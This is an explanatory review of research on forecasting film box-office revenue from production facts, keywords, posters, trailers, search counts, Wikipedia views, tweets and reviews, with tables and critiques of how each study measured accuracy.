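The site's users had written 7,700 different keywords, many of them rare or nearly identical in meaning. To group them, Chao and colleagues turned each keyword into a list of 350 numbers. Of these, 300 came from fastText, software that gives similar numbers to words used in similar ways in ordinary text, and 50 reflected which keywords appear together on the same films. The researchers then clustered keywords with similar numbers. One cluster contains "superhero", "villain", "sidekick" and "supervillain". They got 1,414 clusters, though one passage of the paper gives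 1,140.

They fed these clusters to a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They also gave it the film's genres, age rating, budget, release year and month, the names of its makers and companies, and measures of star power and competition. They trained it in three steps.

The researchers hid one item from each of four groups (genres, keywords, directors and writers, and actors) and trained the network to predict the hidden items from the rest. This step teaches the network which facts tend to go together, without using revenue. It might learn, for instance, to predict the action genre from superhero keywords.

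**Matching keywords to posters.** Words can have a special meaning in films. A "robot" in a film is usually a humanoid character, whereas in ordinary text it may be a mechanical arm in a factory. To capture these meanings, the researchers used software that detects objects in images to find up to 20 objects on each poster, and trained the network to match them with up to six keywords. The similarity between a film's keywords X and a poster's objects Z is

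sim(X, Z) = Σ exp(cos(x, z)), summed over every pair of a keyword x and an object z

where cos(x, z) is close to 1 if the network represents the keyword and the object in similar ways. The training then minimises

loss = −log[ sim(true pair) / (sim(true pair) + Σ sim(false pairs)) ]

The loss falls as the network learns to tell true pairs, which combine a film's keywords with its own poster, from false pairs, which combine one film's keywords with another film's poster. This training doesn't require anyone to label which object goes with which keyword. On the poster of *The Upside* (2019), for example, the cluster that contains "quadriplegia" can match a wheelchair, its tire and the man sitting in it.

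**Predicting revenue.** Finally, Chao and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and fitted a last layer that predicts the base-10 logarithm of revenue. This layer doesn't receive the poster, so the poster affects the forecast only through what the network learned about keywords. They used the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for misses smaller than a factor of 10 and the absolute error minus 0.5 for larger ones. A miss by a factor of 100 adds 1.5 to the loss, compared with 2 under half the squared error. This keeps a few very bad forecasts from dominating the training.

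The researchers tested the models on a random 20% of the films. The last column of the table below converts each model's loss into the factor by which its predictions would be off if the error were the same size for every film.

| Model | Test loss | Change from small BERT | Equivalent miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.3677 | +3.5% | 7.2 times |
| Small BERT, a standard language model | 0.3553 | – | 7.0 times |
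| Long-CLIP, trained to match images and text | 0.3213 | −9.6% | 6.3 times |
| LLaVA, a larger text-and-image model, without the poster | 0.3092 | −13.0% | 6.1 times |
| LLaVA with the poster | 0.3028 | −14.8% | 6.0 times |
| Chao and colleagues' network, without the first two steps | 0.3137 | −11.7% | 6.2 times |
| The same, with missing facts | 0.3102 | −12.7% | 6.1 times |
| The same, with missing facts and posters | 0.3037 | −14.5% | 6.0 times |

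The main reported gain, 14.5%, is relative to the small BERT model. The paper's introduction gives the random forest as the baseline, but the gain over the random forest is about 17%. The random forest also didn't receive the keywords or the names of the cast and crew, so that comparison is uneven.

Most of the improvement over the small BERT model came before the new training steps. BERT received all the facts about a film as one long sentence, with numbers rounded to one decimal place. The researchers' network represented each fact separately and was 11.7% better than BERT even without the first two training steps. Learning to fill in missing facts then lowered the loss by about 1%, and matching posters lowered it by another 2%. LLaVA also improved by about 2% when it received the poster. Both results suggest that a poster adds a little information beyond the other facts.

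The error is as large as a factor of six partly because the dataset includes thousands of very small releases that many other studies leave out. LLaVA's result may overstate its accuracy, because the model may have learned from its training text how some of the test films performed. Its training data run to March 2023, after every film in the test had opened, and the makers' names and the release year are often enough to identify a film. On films released after March 2023, the prediction losses of LLaVA and the researchers' own network both more than doubled.

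The researchers also measured how much content helped by removing the keywords and the features based on them. Content lowered the loss by 6.9% in the network without the first two steps and by 5.9% in the network that had learned to fill in missing facts. Some of this gain may be hindsight, since users can add keywords after a film's release. It is close to the 7.5% gain from using full scripts alongside the budget in the 2010 study, although the two studies use different measures of error. In both studies, content helped much less than the basic facts about a production.

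### Do copycat films earn more?

Chao and colleagues also used the keywords to study imitation. After *The Hunger Games* (2012), for example, studios released *Divergent* and *The Maze Runner* (both 2014), also about young people in a harsh future society. The researchers defined a blockbuster as a film that grossed at least $10 million and at least three times its budget, which gave them 2,486 films. They measured the similarity of two films as the number of keyword clusters they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If each film has six clusters and they share four, the similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. For each blockbuster, they counted the ten most similar films of the next ten years as *copycats*, which gave them 4,211 copycats in all.

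Outside franchises, a typical copycat grossed about $1.6 million and a typical other film about $0.5 million. To separate the effect of being a copycat from the effects of budget and other features, the researchers used LIME, a method for explaining a model's forecasts. They made 5,000 altered versions of each film's data, recorded the network's forecast for each version, and fitted a simple linear formula to the results. Being a copycat raised the forecast by 0.12 on the log scale, or about 32%. The forecast was slightly lower for copycats that were more similar to the blockbuster, and for those that came later in the series of copycats. Belonging to a franchise multiplied the forecast by about 3.5.

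These numbers describe how the network makes its forecasts, so they don't show that a studio would earn 32% more by imitating a hit. As with budgets, the link may partly reflect the studios' own expectations, since the network has no data on advertising spending. LIME also changed the copycat label without changing the keywords that determine it, so some of the altered versions describe films that couldn't exist. A forecaster also can't be sure of the label on the release date, because closer matches may come out later in the ten years and push a film out of the top ten.

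### Trailers

Trailers show how a film will look and sound, which a script can't. *How to make a movie trailer?* relates the emotions in the trailers of 872 films to the films' opening-weekend revenue. Software rates the emotion in the images, words and sound, and the researchers analyse how it changes during the trailer. This can distinguish a trailer that builds to a climax from one that keeps the same tension throughout, even if their average emotion is the same. Here too, a link with revenue wouldn't prove that re-editing a trailer would sell more tickets.

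*Learning Minimal Intra-Genre Multimodal Embedding from Trailer Content and Reactor Expressions*, a study by researchers in Taiwan, combines ordinary facts about a film and the content of its trailer with the natural expressions of people watching the trailer. The researchers reason that people show how they feel while they are absorbed in what they watch, so their expressions may carry information that the trailer alone doesn't. These expressions can be recorded only once the film has a trailer, which is too late for greenlighting but early enough to affect advertising.

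### Language models as forecasters

A general-purpose language model can forecast box office without film-specific training because its general training data includes a lot of text about films. A fair test needs films released after that data ended, since the data may include the box-office results of earlier films.

*Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports a test of this kind in other fields. It compares five language models with conventional machine-learning models on six numerical datasets, all released after the language models' training data ended. Three datasets contained experimental results, and three contained records of bike-share and bus services. Given 100 examples, the language models had an R² between 0.761 and 0.902, and the three best conventional models had an R² between 0.828 and 0.851. Language models can therefore match conventional methods on data that weren't in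 their training, at least in these fields. Film revenue may be harder to predict, because a few hits account for so much of it.

The closest test on films comes from the American cable company Comcast. *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (Agah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well versions of Meta's Llama models could rank new films by how popular they would become. The films came out 6 to 12 months after the models' training data ended. The study defines a "hit" as a film that many people interact with on Comcast's own entertainment platform. The results therefore don't directly show how well the models would predict ticket sales, since people may stream a film at home that they wouldn't pay to see in a cinema.

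The baseline ranked films by how closely their descriptions resembled those of 100 recently popular titles. It picked the most popular film twice as often as a random ordering did. The largest Llama model, given the genre, synopsis, cast, crew, awards and other details, did 28% better than the baseline, or about 2.6 times as well as chance. In a list of ten films, it would pick the most popular one about a quarter of the time. Without the cast, crew and awards, the same model did 17% worse than the baseline, and with only the genre it did 80% worse. The researchers report only relative results, so the actual accuracy is unclear.

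Language models may also prefer critically acclaimed films to high-grossing ones, which would be the wrong bias for predicting box office. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral on 200 well-known films. Of these, 80 were only on a list of critics' favourites, 80 were only on the list of all-time highest-grossing films, and 40 were on both. The study asked each model 20,000 times which of two films it preferred. When one film was only on the critics' list and the other only on the box-office list, the models chose the critics' film between 66% and 88% of the time, and each company's larger model did so more often than its smaller one. *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie*, both on the box-office list, were among the lowest-ranked films.

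Jee and Shaw asked about preference, not revenue, and all the films were already out, so their results don't show that the models would forecast badly. The rankings also depended heavily on what the question asked for. When four of the models were asked to recommend a film to a general audience, their rankings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the preference rankings, while rankings from different wordings of the preference question had correlations of about 0.85. A producer who asks a language model which of two scripts it prefers may therefore get something close to a critic's opinion, and would do better to ask how many tickets each film is likely to sell.

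## Searches, page views and social-media posts

Consumer data cover a film's audience, while the features described so far cover the film, its makers and its release plan. In the weeks before a film opens, potential viewers watch the trailer, search for the title, read about the film and discuss it, and websites record much of this activity. Tickets for most films go on sale only shortly before release, so until then these records are the main sign of demand.

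In *E-Word of Mouth*, a study of 62 films, Craig, Greene and Versaci distinguished whether such records show that people know about a film or that they intend to see it. According to the marketing service WARC, they counted anyone who had viewed the trailer or posted a comment as aware of the film. People have to know about a film before they can intend to see it, but many who know about it have no wish to see it.

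Buzz can distinguish films that otherwise look similar. *How pre-release consumer buzz drives box office performance*, from the Australian business school publication UNSW BusinessThink, compares *Dune: Part Two* and *Furiosa*, two 2024 science-fiction films with famous casts, established franchises and budgets of $190 million and $168 million. Attention to *Dune: Part Two* surged and peaked in February and March, around its release, while the peak for *Furiosa* was much smaller. *Dune: Part Two* grossed $714 million and *Furiosa* $173 million. The pair was chosen after the results were known, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

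### From traces to features

A forecaster first has to decide which posts or searches are about the film. Asur and Huberman (2010), in *Predicting the Future With Social Media*, collected tweets that contained keywords from each film's title. They left out *2012* because they couldn't separate tweets about the film from tweets about the year. De Silva and Compton (2014), in *Prediction of Foreign Box Office Revenues Based on Wikipedia Page Activity*, point out that *Frozen* causes the same problem. Leaving such films out keeps the data clean, but it also leaves them without a forecast.

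Wikipedia avoids the problem of ambiguous titles because each film has its own page, so *Avatar* the film and "avatar" the computing term have separate view counts. Researchers still have to find the right page for every film. Mestyán and colleagues took the titles of 535 films shown in the United States in 2010 from the website Box Office Mojo and compared them with the titles of Wikipedia's film pages, ignoring punctuation and endings such as "(2009 film)". They found pages for 312. Renaming a page splits its views between the old and new names, so they traced the renamings and added the counts together. They also removed edits by automated programs. De Silva and Compton instead searched Google for each title plus the word "film" and accepted a result only if it appeared on a list of Wikipedia's film pages.

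On Twitter (now X), a forecaster can count posts that use the hashtag the studio promotes. *Dynamics of Pre-Release Consumer Buzz* (Schreiner, Mandler and colleagues, 2025) lists an official hashtag for each of its films, such as #ITMovie for *It*, #LifeMovie for *Life* and #mothermovie for *mother!*. Some official hashtags are still ordinary words, such as #Split and #Nerve, which can also appear in unrelated posts. The count also misses people who discuss a film without using its hashtag.

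Studies also differ in how they count online activity. Asur and Huberman divided the number of tweets by the number of hours in which they collected them, while Mestyán and colleagues totaled a page's views up to the day of the forecast. Google's public search data give only relative numbers, so a forecaster needs a fixed point of comparison. Schreiner and colleagues used searches for the letter "c". When they used searches for *Star Trek Beyond* instead, the estimated link between searches and sales barely changed.

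Finally, researchers must choose the period over which to count. Attention rises as the release approaches, so a count from the final week usually predicts revenue best, but by then the studio has spent most of its advertising money. Studies therefore use periods ranging from the final week (Asur and Huberman) to the final eight weeks (Schreiner and colleagues). The period must end before the forecast date, or the count will include people reacting to the film itself.

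### Tweets about 24 films

Asur and Huberman studied 24 wide releases from November 2009 to February 2010. They collected 2.89 million tweets by 1.2 million users, from the week before each film's release to two weeks after it. The average number of tweets per hour before release had a correlation of 0.90 with opening-weekend revenue.

They then fitted several linear regressions and reported adjusted R², which is slightly lower than ordinary R² because it subtracts a penalty for each input. The formula includes this penalty because even a useless input fits some of the chance variation in a sample.

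| Inputs | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Average tweets per hour in the week before release | 0.80 |
| Tweets per hour on each of the seven days | 0.93 |
| The seven daily rates and the number of cinemas | 0.973 |
| Hollywood Stock Exchange prices and the number of cinemas | 0.965 |

Tweet rates and opening revenue varied widely among the films. *Transylmania* drew 2.75 tweets per hour and took $263,941 in its opening weekend, then the lowest opening for any film in more than 1,000 cinemas. *The Twilight Saga: New Moon* drew 1,366 tweets per hour, about 500 times as many, and took $142 million, about 540 times as much. The relation between tweets and revenue was looser among the hits. *Avatar* had 89% as many tweets per hour as *New Moon* but 54% of its opening revenue.

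The R² values overstate how well the models would forecast new films, for two reasons. The model with daily rates and cinemas has eight inputs for only 24 films, and the researchers measured its fit on the same films they used to build it. They also predicted revenue in dollars, so a model that fits two or three big openings well gets a high R² even if its forecasts for small films are poor. The lead in R² over the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a market in play-money shares of films, is only 0.008, which is very little for 24 films.

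Much of the early talk came from advertising. In the week before release, 39.5% of tweets contained a link, often to a trailer or photo, and this share fell to 25.5% the following week. Tweets with links had a correlation of 0.64 with revenue, and retweets had one of 0.50, both well below the 0.90 for all tweets. Asur and Huberman were surprised that promotional material was so weakly correlated with revenue. One possible reason is that studios promote films whether or not the public cares about them.

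### Wikipedia pages of 312 films

Mestyán and colleagues wanted to forecast earlier and for a wider range of films. For each of their 312 films, they counted views of the Wikipedia page, the people who had edited it, the edits, and the edits again with several in a row by the same person counted as one. They added the number of cinemas showing the film on its opening weekend and fitted a separate regression for each day before release.

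Of the four measures, page views correlated most strongly with revenue. Page views alone predicted the opening weekend about as well as the number of cinemas did, and the two together predicted it considerably better than either alone. With all five inputs, R² reached 0.77 about a month before release. The page's length and age did not correlate significantly with revenue.

The 0.77 is more trustworthy than Asur and Huberman's 0.97 because it comes from 10-fold cross-validation, in which each film is forecast by a model fitted only to other films. It still overstates how accurate a forecast could be a month before release, because the model uses the actual number of cinemas on the opening weekend, while a forecaster at that point would have only the distributor's plan.

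To compare Wikipedia with Twitter, Mestyán and colleagues also applied their method to the 24 films from the Twitter study and, as in that study, tested it on the films used for fitting. R² was above 0.925 a month before release and 0.94 a few days before, compared with 0.98 for the Twitter model on the night before release. On 312 films, the Wikipedia data had given an R² of only 0.77. This suggests that much of the Twitter study's high score came from its small set of mostly successful films and its easy test.

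Mestyán and colleagues suggest that many Wikipedia editors follow the film industry closely and work on a film's page long before its release, whereas most tweets come in the last days before release, in response to marketing.

De Silva and Compton repeated the method on 325 films released in the United States in 2013, with page views and the number of screens as the only inputs. R² was about 0.61. (The method did worse in most of the other countries they tried.)

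The two studies seem to disagree about which films are easier to forecast. Mestyán and colleagues found that their model was accurate for hits such as *Iron Man 2*, *Toy Story 3* and *Inception*, but poor for small films such as *Never Let Me Go* and *Animal Kingdom*. De Silva and Compton found that R² rose to almost 0.72 when they removed the 100 highest-grossing films, and suggested that lesser-known films might be easier to predict. The results probably differ because the studies measured error differently. Mestyán and colleagues judged errors on a logarithmic chart, which shows them as multiples, while de Silva and Compton used R² in dollars, which hardly changes even when percentage errors on small films are very large.

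### Google's "92% accuracy"

The best-known claim in this field comes from Google (2013), which analysed 99 of the top films of 2012. Coverage such as Search Engine Land's *Google Claims Searches & Paid Clicks Can Predict Box Office Success* reported that Google could predict opening weekends with 92% accuracy. The model for the day before release used searches and clicks on search advertisements from the previous week, the number of cinemas, and whether the film belonged to a franchise. Another model, for four weeks before release, used searches for the trailer, franchise status and the season, and Google gave its accuracy as 94%.

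These percentages are R² values. Celluloid Junkie's *Dissecting Google's Box Office Prediction Study* (2013) identifies the 92% model as a linear regression and quotes Google's statement that searches alone explain 70% of the variation in box-office performance. De Silva and Compton likewise describe the 94% as the share of variation that Google's model explained.

A model with an R² of 0.92 can still miss a film's opening by much more than 8%. Suppose that opening-weekend revenues in a sample have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of $30 million. The model's typical miss is then 30 × √0.08, or about $8.5 million, which is 8.5% of a $100 million opening but 85% of a $10 million one.

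The sample also made the task easier. Google selected the 99 films from the year's biggest hits, which leaves out any film that many people searched for but few paid to see. Google used its own categories for franchises, including one for films with big midnight openings, such as *The Hunger Games*. Google's announcement gives no results for other films, and Celluloid Junkie criticised the formulas as opaque because Google didn't publish the numbers behind them.

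The forecast made four weeks ahead scored two percentage points higher than the one made the day before. Google's explanation is that people who look for a trailer a month ahead are more interested in the film, even though there are more searches in the final week. With 99 films, the gap is too small to show that the earlier forecast is more accurate.

Google also estimated that a film with 250,000 more searches in the last week before release than a similar film was likely to take up to $4.3 million more in its opening weekend. That is about $17 per search, or roughly two tickets. A film with 20,000 more clicks on its search advertisements could expect up to $7.5 million more, or $375 per click. That is far more than one person would normally spend on tickets, so the clicks must be a sign of interest among many people who never clicked. A studio that bought 20,000 extra clicks should therefore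 not expect $7.5 million in return. Google makes most of its money from search advertising, so it would benefit if studios thought the clicks caused the extra sales.

*Do online searches influence sales or merely predict them?* separates the two effects by using the amount of disagreement among reviewers of related earlier films. It assumes that this disagreement changes how much people search for a new film but affects ticket sales only through those searches. The results depend on this assumption, which is hard to check. The paper estimates that 10% more searches before the release raised opening-week revenue by 4.1%, and 10% more searches in the opening week raised it by 7.4%. From the second week on, searches still predicted revenue well but no longer influenced it.

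### How talk, searches and trailer comments feed one another

Searches, posts and trailer views all rise before a release, so a forecaster who measures only one of them can't tell how much it matters by itself. Schreiner and colleagues studied 330 films released in the United States from 2016 to 2017, each with a domestic gross of at least $3 million. They recorded each film's tweets (which they called communication), Google searches (search) and YouTube comments (participation) every day for the eight weeks before release. They also recorded the studios' social-media posts, trailer releases and advertising.

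They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each quantity on a given day from the recent values of all the quantities. Here each equation used the previous four days of tweets, searches, comments and marketing, along with the day of the week and the time left until release. The researchers could then raise one quantity for a single day and calculate the predicted changes over the next two weeks. The table gives the total predicted change in each behaviour after a rise of one standard deviation.

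| Rise in | Tweets | Searches | YouTube comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2.54% | 1.29% | 0.62% |
| Searches | 0.89% | 2.73% | 0.42% |
| YouTube comments | 0.38% | 0.38% | 1.62% |
| Studio posts about the film | 1.17% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| Studio posts about the trailer | 0.21% | 0.19% | 0.37% |
| Trailer releases | 0.39% | 0.33% | 0.65% |
| Mass-media advertising | no significant effect | no significant effect | no significant effect |

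Tweets, searches and YouTube comments each lead mostly to more of the same, as people who see others talking about a film start to talk about it too. Tweets also have the largest effect on the other two behaviours. Their effect on searches is almost 50% larger than the effect of searches on tweets. Among the studio's own tools, posts about the film that don't feature the trailer increase tweets the most, and new trailers increase YouTube comments the most.

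A separate regression related the three behaviours to opening-weekend revenue, controlling for the number of screens, critics' ratings, advertising, budget, star power, genre and other factors. A 10% increase in tweets was associated with about 2.3% more revenue, compared with 0.9% for YouTube comments and 0.8% for searches. For a film with a $100 million opening, 10% more tweets would mean about $2.3 million more, according to the researchers' interview in the Academy of Marketing Science's *JAMS Q & A Article Feature*. The link between tweets and revenue was stronger for films with a famous cast.

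These effects are much smaller than the raw correlations in the earlier studies because screens and critics' ratings account for a large part of the revenue. A 10% increase in screens was associated with about 6% more revenue. The budget had no significant effect once the model included screens, just as its coefficient shrank in Dey's model after the opening week. The regression's R² was 0.94, but that is for the films used to fit it, and most of it may come from ordinary facts about the films.

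The vector autoregression shows that a rise in one behaviour tends to come before a rise in another, which doesn't prove that the first causes the second. If an actor gives a popular television interview, people may tweet about it that night and search for the film the next morning, and in the equations the tweets would seem to have led to the searches. The minimum gross of $3 million also excludes films that drew some attention and then failed almost completely.

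The lack of any effect from advertising is surprising, and another study did find one. *Advertising and Word-of-Mouth Effects on Pre-launch Consumer Interest* used weekly data and found that 10% more advertising was associated with about 1.9% more searches for a film over four weeks, compared with about 6.4% for 10% more blog posts. The effect of advertising soon faded, while the effect of blog posts lasted. Both studies found that talk among consumers affects interest more than advertising does. In Schreiner and colleagues' regression, advertising was still associated with higher ticket sales, so it may persuade people to buy a ticket without making them talk about the film.

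### Volume and sentiment

Most of these features measure volume, or how much people search for, read about and post about a film. Features can also measure sentiment, or how favourable people are towards the film, but volume is usually the better predictor before release.

The tone of posts written before a film's release is of little help in predicting its opening. Almost nobody has seen the film, so posts express hopes and expectations. The people who post are also mostly looking forward to it, so the tone is nearly always positive and differs little between films. In Asur and Huberman's data, there were 6.29 positive tweets for every negative one about *New Moon* around its release, and 5.02 for *The Blind Side*, which opened on the same weekend. *New Moon*'s ratio was only about a quarter higher, but it took $142 million that weekend, roughly four times the $34 million for *The Blind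 Side*. The number of tweets varies much more than their tone and can differ by a factor of hundreds from one film to another.

Schreiner and colleagues added the favourability of tweets and of YouTube comments to their regression on 330 films. Neither had a significant effect on opening-weekend sales, and the effect of the number of tweets hardly changed. Mestyán and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mishne and Glance, which found that the link between sentiment in blog posts before release and sales was too weak for a useful forecast.

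Volume has a weakness too, because people talk about films they don't plan to see. Wong and colleagues, cited by Mestyán and colleagues, compared tweets about 34 films with reviews on film websites and argued that social media can give forecasts with high precision but low recall. This means that when tweets point to a hit, the forecast is usually right, but many hits don't show up in the tweets.

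Sentiment becomes useful once people have seen the film. Asur and Huberman measured it by paying thousands of online workers to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Three workers labelled each tweet, and the researchers kept only the tweets on which all three agreed. A program trained on these tweets classified 98% of them correctly in cross-validation. Its accuracy on tweets in general is probably lower, because leaving out the tweets people disagreed on removed the hard cases, such as sarcasm.

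They then used the ratio of positive to negative tweets to predict revenue in the second weekend. With the average tweet rate alone, the adjusted R² was 0.79. Adding the number of cinemas raised it to 0.83, and adding the sentiment ratio instead raised it to 0.92. In their main example, *The Blind Side*, the ratio rose from 5.02 to 9.65 after release, and revenue rose from $34 million to $40.1 million in the second weekend, when most films earn less. For *New Moon*, the ratio fell from 6.29 to 5, and revenue fell to $42 million.

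Asur and Huberman concluded that sentiment improves forecasts only after release. But they reported no sentiment regression for the opening weekend, and their evidence that sentiment does not help before release is that tweets contained fewer opinions then. The test by Schreiner and colleagues is better evidence for that claim.

Unlike most people who post about a film before its release, critics have usually seen it. In the regression of Schreiner and colleagues, higher critics' ratings were associated with significantly higher opening revenue, while the favourability of consumers' posts did not matter. *Movie Reviews and Revenues* (Joshi, Das, Gimpel and Smith, 2010) combined words from critics' pre-release reviews with facts about the films in a linear regression, and Mestyán and colleagues give its R² as 0.671. Reviews also mention the genre, the cast, the source novel and the scale of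 the production, so the model may learn from the description as much as from the praise. Reviews tend to appear only in the last days before release, when few decisions about the film remain.

Researchers disagree about how critics affect revenue. *Do Critical Reviews Affect Box Office Revenues Through Community Engagement* (Chiu, Du and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which critics' reviews were related to a film's later and total revenue but not its early revenue, and another in which they affected revenue only in the short term. The first finding suggests that critics predict what audiences will like, and the second that they influence who goes to see a film. In the paper's own analysis of 517 successful films from 2010–2015, good reviews from critics were associated with more posts and reviews by users, so critics' approval may lead the public to write more about a film.

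Studies of users' reviews also disagree about whether sentiment affects revenue. Among the earlier studies listed by Chiu and colleagues, one found that favourable ratings raised film revenue and another found no effect. In the same list, a larger number of reviews was associated with higher sales of films, television shows and video games. Users write most of these reviews after seeing the film, so they wouldn't help a forecaster before release, even if favourable ratings do raise revenue.

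### An epidemic model built on reviews

A newer approach models how attention spreads from person to person. Mestyán and colleagues describe an early version by Ishii and colleagues, who calculated a film's popularity over time from its advertising budget and checked the result against the number of Japanese blog posts. *Predicting Movie Success with Multi-Task Learning* (Xie, 2025) combines a similar idea with a language model applied to reviews.

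Xie borrows the SIR model, which epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. It divides a population of N people into three groups. Susceptible people (S) have come across the film but haven't engaged with it, infected people (I) are posting about it or sharing its trailer, and recovered people (R) have lost interest. The numbers change according to

dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dI/dt = β × S × I / N − γ × I

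dR/dt = γ × I

Here β is the rate at which an engaged person draws in others, and γ is the rate at which engaged people lose interest. The ratio β/γ, the reproduction number, is the number of people one engaged person draws in at the start. If an engaged person draws in one new person every three days and stays interested for ten days, the ratio is about 3.3, and attention grows. If the ratio is below 1, attention fades from the beginning. Xie reports an average ratio of 3.33 for successful films and 0.84 for unsuccessful ones.

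The other part of the system uses a GPT model, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, to score each review on several scales, such as emotional tone. It then combines the scores, giving recent reviews more weight. A neural network uses the combined scores and facts about the production to predict whether the film succeeds and how much it earns. Xie reports that, on 5,840 films from 2004–2024 and about 300,000 reviews, the system correctly classified 96.2% of films as successes or failures and predicted opening-weekend revenue with an R² of 0.946.

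The reviews come from the public pages of IMDb, a film database where viewers rate and discuss films. Xie sorted each film's reviews by date to follow how sentiment develops after release, and describes no cut-off at the release date. Xie notes that the study contains no future information because all the data describe past events. But every film in the dataset had already opened when Xie collected the data. A forecast can use only reviews written before the film's own opening weekend, and most of these were written later.

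The model's inputs therefore contain information about the outcome it is meant to predict. A film that millions of people see in its first weekend collects reviews quickly, so the rate of new reviews reflects tickets already sold. The reproduction number has the same problem, since it may be high because the film was a hit. Xie's own test fits this explanation. Removing both the sentiment scores and the epidemic model reduced the share of correct classifications by 31.4%, to roughly two thirds, and almost doubled the average error in the revenue forecasts. The remaining model, which relies on facts about the production, is closer to what a forecaster could use before the release.

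A forecaster could avoid later data by fitting the epidemic model to daily tweets or searches that end a week before the opening, and by giving the language model only the comments under the trailer. The results for 330 films suggest that the epidemic model would keep most of the useful signal but that the trailer comments would add little, since the tone of comments before release had no significant effect on sales.

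## What consumer data add to other forecasts

Films that open well usually attract more searches, page views and tweets, but they also usually have bigger budgets and more screens, which forecasters already know. A new kind of data is worth collecting only if it makes the existing forecast more accurate. Even a feature that correlates strongly with revenue may not improve the forecast, because it may duplicate information in the other features.

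### Testing for added value

To measure what consumer data add, a researcher first builds a baseline, a model that uses only ordinary facts such as genre, budget and planned screens, and records its errors on films that played no part in the fitting. The researcher then adds the consumer data, fits the same kind of model to the same training films, and records the errors on the same test films. If E is the average squared error on the test films, then

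share of error removed = 1 − E(baseline with consumer data) / E(baseline)

If adding consumer data to a forecast lowers its squared error from 100 to 80, the data have removed 20% of the error. Both forecasts must be tested on films that weren't used for training, because even a useless feature can improve the fit to the training films. They must also use the same algorithm, or some of the improvement may come from a better method rather than from the data.

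How much a feature adds depends on how far it overlaps with the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the number of screens alone, with a correlation of 0.9 with revenue, and searches have a correlation of 0.85 with revenue. Each looks like an excellent predictor, with an R² of 0.81 for screens and 0.72 for searches. When a linear regression uses both, R² rises above the baseline's by

gain = (0.85 − 0.9 × c)² / (1 − c²)

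where c is the correlation between searches and screens. If c is 0.9, the gain is 0.008, and R² rises from 0.81 to only 0.82. If c is 0.7, the gain is 0.095, and R² reaches 0.90. The same search data are therefore nearly worthless in one case and very useful in the other, and their own correlation with revenue is 0.85 in both. For films, the overlap is likely to be large, since cinemas and distributors watch the public's reaction to a trailer before they settle the number of screens.

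Some of the best-known studies don't report how well their models predict without consumer data. Google reported an R² of 0.70 for searches alone and 0.92 for searches, clicks, cinemas and franchise status together. It didn't report the figure for cinemas and franchise status alone, which is needed to work out how much searches and clicks added. Asur and Huberman's four regressions include none on the number of cinemas alone, so it is unknown how much of their 0.973 came from tweets.

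### Search counts against a baseline

In *What Can Search Predict?* (2009), Sharad Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo used the number of searches to forecast the opening-weekend box office of films, the first-month sales of video games and the chart positions of songs, typically days or weeks ahead. They compared these forecasts with models built on other public data. Searches predicted all three outcomes, but the other models often did better. Adding searches to those models generally brought modest improvements.

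Goel argues more broadly that a measure of accuracy means little without something to compare it with. A forecaster who predicts clouds every day in Cold Bay, Alaska, will be right 97% of the time, because the town has only about ten sunny days a year. Searches for flu symptoms had a correlation of about 0.95 with flu cases, but simple statistical models without search data did about as well or better. Goel still considered search data useful where a good baseline is hard to build or a small gain in accuracy is valuable, because the data are cheap, available immediately and cover almost any product.

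Kulkarni's doctoral dissertation from the same period, *Using Online Search Data to Forecast New Product Sales* (2010), seems to report much stronger results. Kulkarni fitted a model of searches and opening-weekend sales to 48 films and used it to forecast 15 others. The average error was 9.46%, or 3.20% when the model included advertising spending.

These are percentages of the natural logarithm of sales, so the errors in dollars are far larger. For sales of $10 million, the logarithm is about 16.1, and 9.46% of that is about 1.5, which puts the forecast off by a factor of about 4.6. Even the 3.20% error puts it off by a factor of about 1.7.

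The 15 forecasts also didn't use searches for the films themselves. The model divides films into two groups by genre, rating and competition, with typical openings of about $3.1 million and $5.2 million, so every forecast made without advertising data must fall between those amounts. For *Happy Feet*, a 2006 animated hit, the stated error was 12.27%, but the forecast was only about one-eighth of the actual opening. The fall in error from 9.46% to 3.20% shows that advertising spending helps predict openings. It doesn't show what searches would add to a forecast that already uses advertising, because Kulkarni didn't test a model with advertising alone.

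The dissertation offers evidence that searches are available early. Of its 63 films, 61 drew searches throughout the eight weeks before release, but most were advertised in only two to five of those weeks. A studio could therefore look at searches before its main campaign began, when it could still change the campaign. Goel's results concern how much searches add to a good forecast, and searches may be more useful earlier, when few other data are available.

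### What tweets added

The largest measured gains come from the economists Steven Lehrer and Tian Xie, who used Twitter data from October 2010 to June 2013. *Box Office Buzz* (2016) began with films that had budgets of $20–100 million, apparently 94 of them, judging by the share of films in each genre. The baseline used genre, age rating, budget, and the number of screens and weeks in cinemas that the studio planned about six weeks before the opening.

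The Twitter features measured volume and sentiment in each of five periods, from four weeks before release to the last three days. An algorithm measured sentiment by scoring each emotional word or icon in the tweets that mentioned a film and averaging the scores. Lehrer and Xie set aside 10, 20, 30 or 40 films at random, fitted their models to the rest and forecast the films they had set aside. They repeated this 10,001 times for each size of test set and reported the median error.

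A second study, Lehrer and Xie's *The Bigger Picture* (2018), dropped the limit on budgets, covered 178 films and tried many more algorithms, including a form of bagging, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. The table shows how much adding the Twitter features reduced error with the same algorithm. The first study's figures are for an ordinary linear regression, and the second's are for the bagging method.

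| Test films | First study, squared error | First study, absolute error | Second study, squared error | Second study, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −46% | −28% | −67% | −37% |
| 20 | −42% | −27% | −55% | −36% |
| 30 | −35% | −23% | −59% | −46% |
| 40 | −24% | −13% | −58% | −45% |

The absolute error, the average miss in dollars, is easier to interpret. In the second study, Twitter data cut it by more than a third. If the baseline missed by $10 million on average, the model with tweets would miss by about $5.5–6.5 million.

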